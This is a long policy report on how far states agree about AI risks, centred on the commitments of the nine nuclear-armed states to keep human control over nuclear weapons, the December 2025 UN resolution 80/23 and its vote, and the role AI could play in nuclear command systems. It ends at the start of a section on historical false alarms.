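# Where States Agree on AI Risks: Biological Weapons and Human Control of Nuclear Weapons

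## What does it mean for states to agree on an AI risk?

Governments disagree about most questions of AI policy, but many take similar public positions on two dangers: AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and AI could take over the decision to use a nuclear one. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, shows that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all affirmed that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly put that principle into resolution 80/23. It passed with 118 votes, but France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it and China abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School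 of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. The next section explains why none of the five supported it.

Someone could look at this record and report that the five agree, and someone else could report that they do not, and both would have a case. "Agreement" can mean anything from a shared worry to a treaty with inspectors. It helps to separate five levels:

1. States name the same concern.
2. They state the same principle.
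3. They share a definition of that principle.
4. They undertake to act on it.
5. They accept a means of checking that they have acted.

A state can agree at one level without agreeing at the next. Russia, for example, supported human control at the second level but rejected it at the third. In a comment to the UN in December 2024, it called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint but opposed writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define the phrase. On nuclear weapons, states broadly accept human control but have no consensus on what it consists of, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. The Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to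 put the principle into practice.

States can also skip a level of agreement by each promising to keep human control of nuclear weapons while meaning different things by "human control." They can then all keep the promise without changing anything they do.

### The basic terms

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders, and carry and authenticate orders to nuclear forces. The American network contains over 200 programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The 30 specialists at the workshop it summarises thought AI was fairly safe in maintenance and logistics, and much riskier where it would help leaders decide under time pressure. In China, as SIPRI describes it, NC3 refers mainly to software and applications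 for technical command systems, while the American definition also includes planning, decision-making and the management of forces. If China and the United States both promised to keep NC3 under human control, their promises would therefore cover different things.

A human is *in the loop* when a system cannot act until a person has chosen and authorised the action. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because the warning came too late or communications failed, a weapon with a human on the loop still fires, while one with a human in the loop does not. *Human control* is the wider principle that people make the decision and can judge, refuse or reverse what a machine proposes. Governments have not agreed on a definition of human control, and SIPRI notes that a country may equate it with either arrangement.

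The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and its members review it at a conference about every five years. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which diplomats call the P5 because they also hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty, so a promise by the P5 covers five of the nine nuclear-armed states.

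The central treaty on biological weapons is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, and it has no inspection body. AI adds the question of *uplift*, which is how much more likely or able a person is to complete a harmful task with AI than with other sources, such as the internet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people in 100 complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 15 in 100 complete it with an AI model. The uplift is then five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. A model that answers every question correctly may still give no uplift if the same people would have found the answers without it.

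A *confidence-building measure* is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting forces. *Verification* is how one party checks that another is doing what it promised. Syria's chemical weapons show what inspectors can and cannot establish. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, but in September 2024 the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons still could not call Syria's declaration accurate and complete, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* (2024). The BWC has no organisation to carry out such checks.

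### What each form of agreement binds

The least demanding form of agreement is a unilateral statement, in which a government describes its own policy. India made one at the UN on 19 October 2026, when its delegate, the member of parliament Manish Tewari, said that India espouses the principle that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a statement can be legally binding. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing, with the intention of being bound, that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. Espousing a principle is a weaker commitment than that. News India Times' *India Pushes For “Human-in-the-Loop” AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that in the same debate India said it was ready to turn another of its unilateral policies, the pledge never to use nuclear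 weapons first, into a multilateral legal arrangement, but the article mentions no such offer on AI.

More states can adopt the same position through unilateral statements, without negotiating. In February 2025, a Federation of American Scientists workshop counted four of the five major nuclear powers as supporting human control of nuclear weapons. By July 2026, the Arms Control Association counted all five.

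For a joint leaders' statement, governments negotiate a single text that each can later quote to the others. In January 2022, the leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5) issued one affirming that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Such a statement usually creates a political rather than legal commitment, so a government that breaks it loses credibility but cannot be taken to court.

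Leaders often meet without agreeing on a text. Each side then publishes its own account, or readout. Two readouts are good evidence of agreement only where they overlap. If one government reports that both leaders accepted a principle and the other government's readout omits it, outsiders have only the first government's description of what the second thinks.

States may endorse or decline a summit declaration, and it politically commits those that endorse it, so the list of endorsers matters at least as much as the wording. The 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in South Korea, produced a "Blueprint for Action" with a passage on human control in nuclear decisions. SIPRI names France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the endorsers.

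On matters of this kind, the UN Charter only lets the General Assembly make recommendations, however strongly it words a resolution. In the first paragraph of resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight. In the second, it only "urges" nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to that effect, and to inform other states voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. Mennesson and Harjani say the resolution is not legally binding, though they think it creates expectations about responsible conduct.

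Adoption by vote is also weak evidence of how many states agree, because a UN committee needs only more votes in favour than against, and abstentions do not count. In November 2026 one committee approved a draft on the governance of non-military AI with 79 votes in favour, although 57 states voted against and 47 abstained, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

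A vote also does not commit a government to vote the same way the following year. The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The UN recorded the vote on the second resolution as 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States objected largely to the forum, saying in its explanation of vote that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". A state can therefore vote against a resolution while accepting the principle in it, which makes votes a poor guide to the second level of agreement.

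States adopt a text by consensus when no delegation objects and it passes without a vote. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention this way in 2024. A delegation may dislike a text and stay silent, so consensus does not mean that every state supports it. Consensus adds no legal force, but it makes it harder for a government to claim later that it had always opposed the text.

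States normally use treaties when they want to bind themselves in law, but a treaty binds only its parties, and only while it is in force. New START, which capped American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports a speech in which the president of the General Assembly noted that no binding limits apply to those arsenals for the first time since 1972.

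### Why consensus gives each state a veto

Several of the forums that deal with weapons work only by consensus, so a single objection stops a draft. Its supporters can't outvote a few opposed states, as they could under majority voting. They have to satisfy whichever government wants the draft least, and that government knows it. The result tends to be the strongest text that the least willing state will tolerate.

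The talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty framework, ended in November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. Nearly 100 of 128 states wanted such rules, but a few military powers refused, and the agreed text leaves the legal status of any future accord open, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI ‘Killer Robots’* (2026). States can also veto procedure. Russian objections to the rules of the meeting had already forced the cancellation of several formal sessions that week.

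A consensus rule can leave states with no agreed text, as happened when the NPT review conference ended in May 2026. In October a General Assembly committee, which can decide by vote, adopted a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons with 150 states in favour. China and Russia were among the seven against, and the United States and France were among the 25 that abstained, as Jiji Press reports in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Voting produced a text, but without the support of states whose weapons it concerns. Powerful governments insist on consensus because other states could otherwise outvote them on resolutions about their own arsenals. The rule keeps these governments in the negotiations, and any commitment adopted under it has no declared opponents.

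### Why it matters who agrees

At a U.N. conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). The 75 parties have bound themselves by treaty, the firmest form of agreement, but they have no nuclear forces whose procedures they could change.

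In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was one sentence long, had no legal force and defined no terms, but each government could carry it out by giving orders to its own military. The American policy has also outlasted the Biden administration. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the NPT conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases", according to the Arms Control Association. By contrast, the United States reversed its vote on military AI at the UN after the same change of government.

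A large majority of states can still do things that two powers cannot or will not do. It can keep a subject on the agenda, as resolution 80/23 did by scheduling another debate for 2026, and it speaks for countries that would suffer in a nuclear war without having any say in it. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that four of the P5 opposed even a non-binding text because they wanted to guard against the expectations it might create. That is plausible, although governments that just disliked the draft would have voted the same way. A small group can keep its definitions to itself and drop the commitment when it becomes inconvenient, and an agreement between two powers leaves the other seven nuclear-armed states uncommitted.

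It is at least clear that an agreement on nuclear weapons has to include the nine states that have them. There is no comparable list for biological weapons, because the person governments worry about may not work for any state, and may live in one country while using an AI model from another.

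## What have nuclear-armed states promised about AI, and why did none vote for the UN resolution?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control or said they support the principle. None of the nine voted for UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, which also called for human control, partly because the promises and the resolution use similar words to cover different things.

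### The promises in order

An early official proposal came from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress. In January 2021 it recommended that the main nuclear powers each affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to talk to Russia and China about how AI could affect stability in a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's survey of national positions.

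The British government made the earliest promise in that survey. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, it promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The promise applied regardless of any use of AI in Britain's strategic systems, so it did not rule out such use. Britain also urged the other nuclear powers to make the same commitment.

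Two months later, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint working paper to the NPT review conference. In it they committed themselves to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. This is broader than a promise that a person will decide, because it also covers the actions that inform the decision and carry it out. The conference ended without an agreed document, so the commitment remained that of the three governments.

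In October 2022, the Biden administration put its own version into the Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of American nuclear policy. It replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop" and specified that this applied to the president's decisions to start and end nuclear use.

The Blueprint for Action, which states negotiated at the Seoul summit on military AI in September 2024, contains the joint sentence almost unchanged. Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, and so accepted wording that three Western powers had drafted. China did not endorse it, but the Blueprint dealt with military AI as a whole, so this does not show that Beijing objected to the nuclear sentence in particular.

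China did accept a shorter statement that November, without the words about informing and executing the decision. Meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the need to weigh the risks of military AI more carefully, but made no commitment to do so.

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared that AI should not weaken the policy of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. "Positive" means that a person has to do something before the order goes ahead. This clause covers carrying out the order, but not the information on which the president acted. The executive branch's policy covers both, but a president can rewrite it without asking Congress.

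In the same period, the UN asked governments for their views on military AI under a December 2024 resolution. Pakistan noted in its submission that some states had committed to "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and called this "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". It did not, however, spell out a matching promise about its own forces.

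China published a white paper on arms control in November 2025, shortly before the General Assembly voted on resolution 80/23. The paper called for people to bear ultimate responsibility and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, so that none would act without authorisation. The passage doesn't single out nuclear weapons, and Beijing did not define "relevant". The only Chinese commitment in the Arms Control Association's record that explicitly mentions the decision to use nuclear weapons is the sentence from Lima.

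India followed in February 2026, when its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".

Three governments then described their policies in national reports for the 2026 NPT review conference. The United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" both for informing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use and for executing them. Biden's similar 2022 promise covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision, but the 2026 version omits that phrase. The omission could make the promise broader, because it no longer excludes actions that somebody considers uncritical, or looser, because one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it.

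Russia reported that it ensures "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. The English is an unofficial machine translation, so individual words may be inexact. France referred to the 2022 joint commitment under the heading "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use".

The survey records no statement by Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise anything about how it would decide to use them. A North Korean law adopted in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces and provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't mention AI, and "automatically" may well refer to standing orders for officers rather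 than to a machine. Still, it provides for a case in which nobody would need to decide at the time, which is close to the opposite of what the others have promised.

### What each promise covers

The table gives each state's most specific wording on AI, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, and its vote on resolution 80/23, as RSIS reports it.

| State | Wording | Date | Scope | Vote on 80/23 |
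|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | May 2026; similar in October 2022 | The decision and the actions that inform and execute it | Against |
| United Kingdom | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | August 2022 | The decision and the actions that inform and execute it | Against |
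| France | Same joint text as the United Kingdom | August 2022; cited again in 2026 | The decision and the actions that inform and execute it | Against |
| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | 2026 | The whole nuclear field, without naming any action | Against |
| China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | November 2024 | The decision only | Abstained |
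| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | February 2026 | Decisions only | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Decisions only, though the Seoul text it endorsed goes further | Abstained |
| Israel | None on record | – | – | Against |
| North Korea | None on record | – | – | Against |

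The scope of a promise matters if, for example, sensors pick up what might be a missile launch. Software classifies the signal, predicts where the missiles will land and ranks the possible responses. A president then has a few minutes to pick one. A government that promised only that a human would decide has kept its word, even if no analyst checked whether the launch was real. Under the joint paper of 2022, people would also have to be involved in the assessment.

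A promise that covers only the decision also leaves a gap after it, because a government could still automate authenticating the order, passing it on and carrying it out. People doing these jobs have a chance to notice that an order is forged, garbled or out of date.

The wider formula also has weaknesses, because each government judges for itself which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean anything from an independent assessment to a glance at a screen. None of these sentences addresses the technical question of how much time, information and authority a person would need. The table also does not rank how safely the nine states run their forces. China may follow stricter rules than the Lima sentence requires, and that sentence may have been the most that both delegations could agree on.

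### Why Russia rejects "meaningful human control"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into diplomacy in the 2010s. They added "meaningful" to exclude control that is only literal, such as that of a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

Russia does not object to human control as such. Its December 2024 comment to the UN treated the human decision-maker as responsible for using force and listed several ways for people to exercise control. But Russia wanted to keep undefined phrases out of international agreements, including "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which is close to the Pentagon's own wording. It also rejected references to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

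The legal objection is fair. If a treaty requires "meaningful" control, someone has to decide which arrangements qualify, and a state that signs before anyone has settled the test can't know what it has accepted. Other governments could later call a Russian system non-compliant by a standard that Russia never agreed to.

However, states usually deal with an undefined term by negotiating a definition, while Russia proposes to leave the terms out. Its own report to the NPT conference uses the phrase "decisive role", which is just as vague and which international law does not define either. Russia alone decides what "decisive" means in its own report, but in a shared text it would have to accept others' interpretations.

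Russia's comment was about weapons with AI in general, not only nuclear forces. But it still matters for any future nuclear text, because Pakistan has endorsed human control over nuclear decisions in the exact words that Russia wants to keep out of agreements.

### What leaders said in late 2026

The leaders of the largest nuclear powers met several times in 2026, and people have since cited three statements from those meetings as progress on AI and nuclear weapons.

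Trump received Xi in Washington in September. According to the Chinese readout, Xi told him that the two countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse. The headline of Stan (2026), *'Always under human control'*, quotes Xi at the same talks, where he was referring to AI as a whole. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists agreement that Iran should keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. It also lists an AI dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and a planned memorandum on military crisis communication, but nothing on AI in nuclear decisions. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

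The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television network CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he called SI, the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, has his exact words, and they describe the understanding in three ways:

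- Humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are different commitments. A single drone strike is a military decision, but few people would call it a major operation, so it would fall under the first version and outside the third. All three would presumably cover a nuclear launch. At most, they require a human to be "involved", which is weaker than requiring a human to decide, and the first version is even worded as if the machine makes the decision.

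Bessent is also the only source for the military part. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. According to Xinhua's account of the meeting, relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, which is compatible with what Bessent said but does not confirm it. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference on the same day as Bessent's interview, and had earlier told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that the White House had not answered a request for more detail by publication.

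These grounds are not enough to dismiss the understanding. A treasury secretary who invented a concession by Xi would risk a public denial from Beijing, and leaders sometimes agree on things that their staff never write down. But a Chinese officer cannot be expected to act on an American television interview, and nobody could later show that either side had broken the understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions must stay with people. He also said that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. The Lima sentence is still more useful for nuclear weapons than the later understanding, because it mentions them and specifies what people are to control, but neither Bessent's account nor China's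 list of the September outcomes repeats it.

Later on 19 November Putin joined Trump and Xi, and the three issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the official Chinese version in full. The White House and the Russian foreign ministry published similar versions. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) found that the versions differ mainly in the order of the countries and leaders. None of the declaration's four points mentions AI. They cover reform of the United Nations, the supply of refined petroleum, the limits of the International Criminal Court, and nuclear weapons.

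The three countries reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan used these words in 1984, and he and Mikhail Gorbachev issued them jointly in Geneva the following year. The P5 repeated them in January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine. The three countries also made a new promise, that they "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation, but they set no date or agenda and did not say how senior the participants would be.

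Such a dialogue could cover AI and crisis communication. Xi raised crisis communication at the meeting, calling for mechanisms "to minimize miscalculation" (DeCamp, 2026, *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines*). But the governments may have other priorities. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), Trump wants an arms control deal that includes China, but China has less reason to accept limits because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. In the same article, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says Trump's showmanship could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

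### What resolution 80/23 asks for

Mexico proposed the resolution in October 2025. The UN General Assembly lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors, and Bolivia and Brazil among those that joined later. All six original sponsors are parties to the nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The preamble opens by calling nuclear disarmament and the elimination of nuclear weapons "the only absolute guarantee" against their use. The P5 accepted nearly the same words at the NPT review conferences of 2000 and 2010, so the line is less provocative than it may look.

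The preamble also describes the worry behind the text. AI-enabled decision-making in NC3 could reduce human control, distort the picture on which leaders act and leave them less time to respond. The operative paragraphs, which contain what the Assembly actually asks for, then do four things:

1. The Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, with or without AI, until states have eliminated the weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints this paragraph in full.
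2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this, and to inform others voluntarily.
3. It stresses that states need a common understanding and confidence-building measures, which they should develop in existing disarmament bodies.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, in 2026.

China and India have promised human control over decisions, and the three Western powers over critical actions. The resolution's first paragraph asks for "control and oversight" of entire nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including parts that no one would call critical. On the broad American understanding of NC3, those parts include a program that schedules maintenance for a communications relay. The text could be read strictly, as requiring a person to control that program too, or more loosely, as allowing many functions to be automated provided that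 people remain in charge of the whole system. A government worried about how others might one day quote the text has a reason to assume the strict reading.

### How states voted

The draft passed in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Argentina and Burundi were among the eight, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to UN General Assembly records. The remaining 22 of the 193 members did not vote. Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

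A divided vote was normal for the committee, which held recorded votes on 49 of its 63 drafts that session, according to the United Nations. The vote on its resolution on military AI in general is a better comparison. The committee approved that resolution by 166 to 5 with 5 abstentions, the Arms Control Association reports. The United States and Russia opposed both resolutions, but about 50 states that supported the general one did not support the one on nuclear command. Their reason must have been the nuclear subject or the drafting, because both texts came from the same committee in the same weeks.

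Mennesson and Harjani, the RSIS analysts, summarise the reasons that governments gave:

- **Russia** called it premature for the General Assembly to discuss the issue before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
- **France, the United Kingdom and the United States** said that they could not support a text that left out the potential benefits of AI for NC3.
- **China** abstained, with reasoning similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states.
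- **Pakistan** said that the text missed risks of AI outside NC3. It also complained that the sponsors had overlooked how much states differ in managing these systems and in what they disclose about them.

They record no explanation from India, Israel or North Korea.

The Western complaint about benefits has some basis. AI might detect a false alarm that tired operators would miss, or find a working communications route after an attack has destroyed the usual one, and either could make a mistaken launch less likely. A text that treats AI in NC3 only as a danger could make such uses harder to defend at home. However, the first paragraph calls for human control over systems "that integrate artificial intelligence technology", not for the removal of AI from NC3.

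To address both of Pakistan's complaints, the resolution would have to be more demanding of nuclear-armed states in one way, by dealing with risks beyond NC3, and less demanding in another, by allowing for differences in disclosure.

### Did they object to scrutiny or to the text?

One explanation for the vote is that nuclear-armed states will not let outsiders examine how they run their forces. The main evidence is that the resolution required so little of them. It has no inspections, reporting format or deadline. Governments share information voluntarily and can withhold anything by citing national security. Most of these states had already affirmed human control in some form, so if outside interest in the subject did not bother them, they could have supported the text and given up almost nothing.

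Russia's explanation also fits this reading, since it amounts to saying that the nuclear powers should talk first and everyone else later. If Russia had objected only to the order, it would probably have pressed for those talks, but the Arms Control Association found none under way seven months after the vote. In November 2026, Russia, China and the United States promised a dialogue that might include such talks, but they did not say it would.

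The Western explanation is also incomplete, because China gave similar reasons but abstained. The missing sentence about benefits may explain why France, Britain and the United States did not vote in favour, but it can't by itself explain why they voted against.

The other reading is that they objected to this text and this forum. The three Western powers presented a broader commitment than China's at meetings with many non-nuclear states, first at the NPT conference in 2022 and then in Seoul. They are unlikely to have done so if they wanted to keep those states out of the discussion. The United States had also declared its opposition to UN control over AI in any field, which would have led it to vote against even a much milder draft. And the demand in the resolution's first paragraph goes further than anything these states have promised.

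Later statements also count against the idea that nuclear-armed states simply refuse to disclose their policies. India, Russia and the United States all voted against the resolution or abstained, but within six months each had published a statement affirming a human role in nuclear decisions, which is roughly what the resolution's second paragraph urges. This does not show that the resolution caused the statements, since governments prepare national reports for every NPT review conference and the American sentence mostly repeats a policy from 2022.

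The evidence suggests that these governments are willing to describe their policies in their own words but resist letting a majority of other states set the terms or ask follow-up questions. They seem to object to scrutiny without insisting on complete secrecy. This explanation fits Russia best, because Russia said as much. It also fits the United States, although general hostility to UN work on AI would have produced the same vote. France and Britain are harder to place. They said they objected to the drafting, and they have not shown the general hostility that the United States has, so different wording might have persuaded them at least to abstain. Pakistan's abstention looks like a real disagreement with the text, since it had already endorsed both the principle and the broader Seoul formula. There is too little on record to choose an explanation for Israel or North Korea.

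*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, describes the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, still limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The commitments are indeed uneven, since seven nuclear-armed states have stated positions that differ in scope and two have stated none. The common understanding that the resolution's third paragraph calls for would have to start from these differences.

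### What followed in 2026

The NPT review conference in the spring of 2026 was the first large opportunity to bring the positions closer. It includes the P5 and nearly all non-nuclear states, and it works by consensus, so a majority could not have imposed terms on any nuclear power. It ended in May without an agreed document, as it had in 2015 and 2022, so any language on AI in its drafts was not adopted. The only remaining statements on AI are those that individual governments wrote about themselves in their national reports, without negotiation.

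The subject then returned to the First Committee in October, as the resolution had arranged. India used the debate to restate its support for keeping a human in the loop. Public reporting up to early December 2026 leaves it unclear whether the committee adopted a new text on AI and nuclear command, and if so how the nine voted. (The draft on AI governance that passed with 79 votes in November came from a different debate and excludes military uses.)

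A second vote could test the explanations that governments gave in 2025. The sponsors could acknowledge that AI may help prevent false alarms. They could also narrow the demand for human control from whole systems to the actions that inform and execute a decision about using nuclear weapons, which is the wording France, Britain and the United States used in 2022. If those three still voted against the resolution, the wording was probably not what stopped them from supporting it in 2025.

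## What would human control of nuclear decisions require in practice?

A president who alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons still relies on other people and machines to detect an attack, judge whether it is real, set out the options and carry out the order. Human control therefore requires more than having a person make the final decision. That person needs time to think and some evidence that doesn't come from the system that raised the alarm, and the people who carry out the order need a chance to notice if something is wrong.

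### From sensor to launch

American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with AI, explains them in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). All five serve what the Federation of American Scientists calls the "always/never" mission: the weapons should always work when the president orders their use, and never be used without that order.

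In a missile attack, the whole sequence from detection to launch might have to fit into half an hour, roughly the time a land-based missile takes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half that time. The American, British and French promises cover the whole sequence because they include the actions that inform and execute the decision, while the Chinese, Indian and Pakistani promises cover only the decision itself.

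The first step is detection. Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile some minutes later. AI could help tell missiles from other objects. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to do this using an object's speed, shape and altitude, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States already uses an older kind of AI, with rules written by people, to combine early-warning data from several command centres.

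Officers then assess whether the signal means an attack. Agahi describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot a sensor whose readings look faulty. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, has announced plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

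Next, someone briefs the president, and a language model could condense hundreds of reports into a page for that briefing. Public reporting does not establish whether NC3 contains any generative AI, such as language models. Shanahan worries more about AI reaching nuclear planners indirectly. American agencies are testing language models for other work, and a planner could unknowingly read an assessment that includes a model's output. The Western promises also cover the briefing, but officials can't apply them to AI they don't know was used.

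The US president chooses among options that planners have mostly prepared in advance. AI could revise these options as targets move, or predict how an opponent would respond to each. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop considered planning and targeting among the riskier uses of AI, because good data are scarce and the stakes are high. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping the AI subordinate to humans, but he did not say which decisions.

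The order itself is the one step that every promise covers, and no government has announced a plan to give it to AI.

The president then must authenticate the order with a code. A command centre sends an encoded message, which crews compare with their own codes. AI could help to verify identities and signals, or to keep communications working when an opponent is jamming them. It could also help an attacker. Shanahan mentions fabricated audio or video of political leaders, which would fail a code check but could mislead the people assessing the crisis. Under American law, AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities.

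Finally, crews launch the weapons. The clearest public plan for AI at this stage is for maintenance. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reports that the US Air Force keeps data on its ageing land-based missiles in 60 disconnected systems and wants a single AI interface for it. Such a tool would help keep the missiles working but would play no role in firing them.

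Experts disagree about how much AI is already used in this chain. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had reported that the American military had used narrow AI tools for years to process early-warning data. They may disagree partly about whether a program that follows written rules counts as AI. But Northrop Grumman's software for missile warning learns from data, so Shanahan's statement looks too strong for that step, though it holds up better for the decision itself.

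AI in nuclear operations is not a Pentagon priority either. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say it is "taking a back seat" to uses such as intelligence analysis and office work. Much of the American system is also too old to run modern AI. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, named both NC3 modernisation and AI integration among the Pentagon's current efforts, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. Nearly all of this evidence is American, and the other eight nuclear-armed states disclose much less.

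### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, although the president was not on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system.

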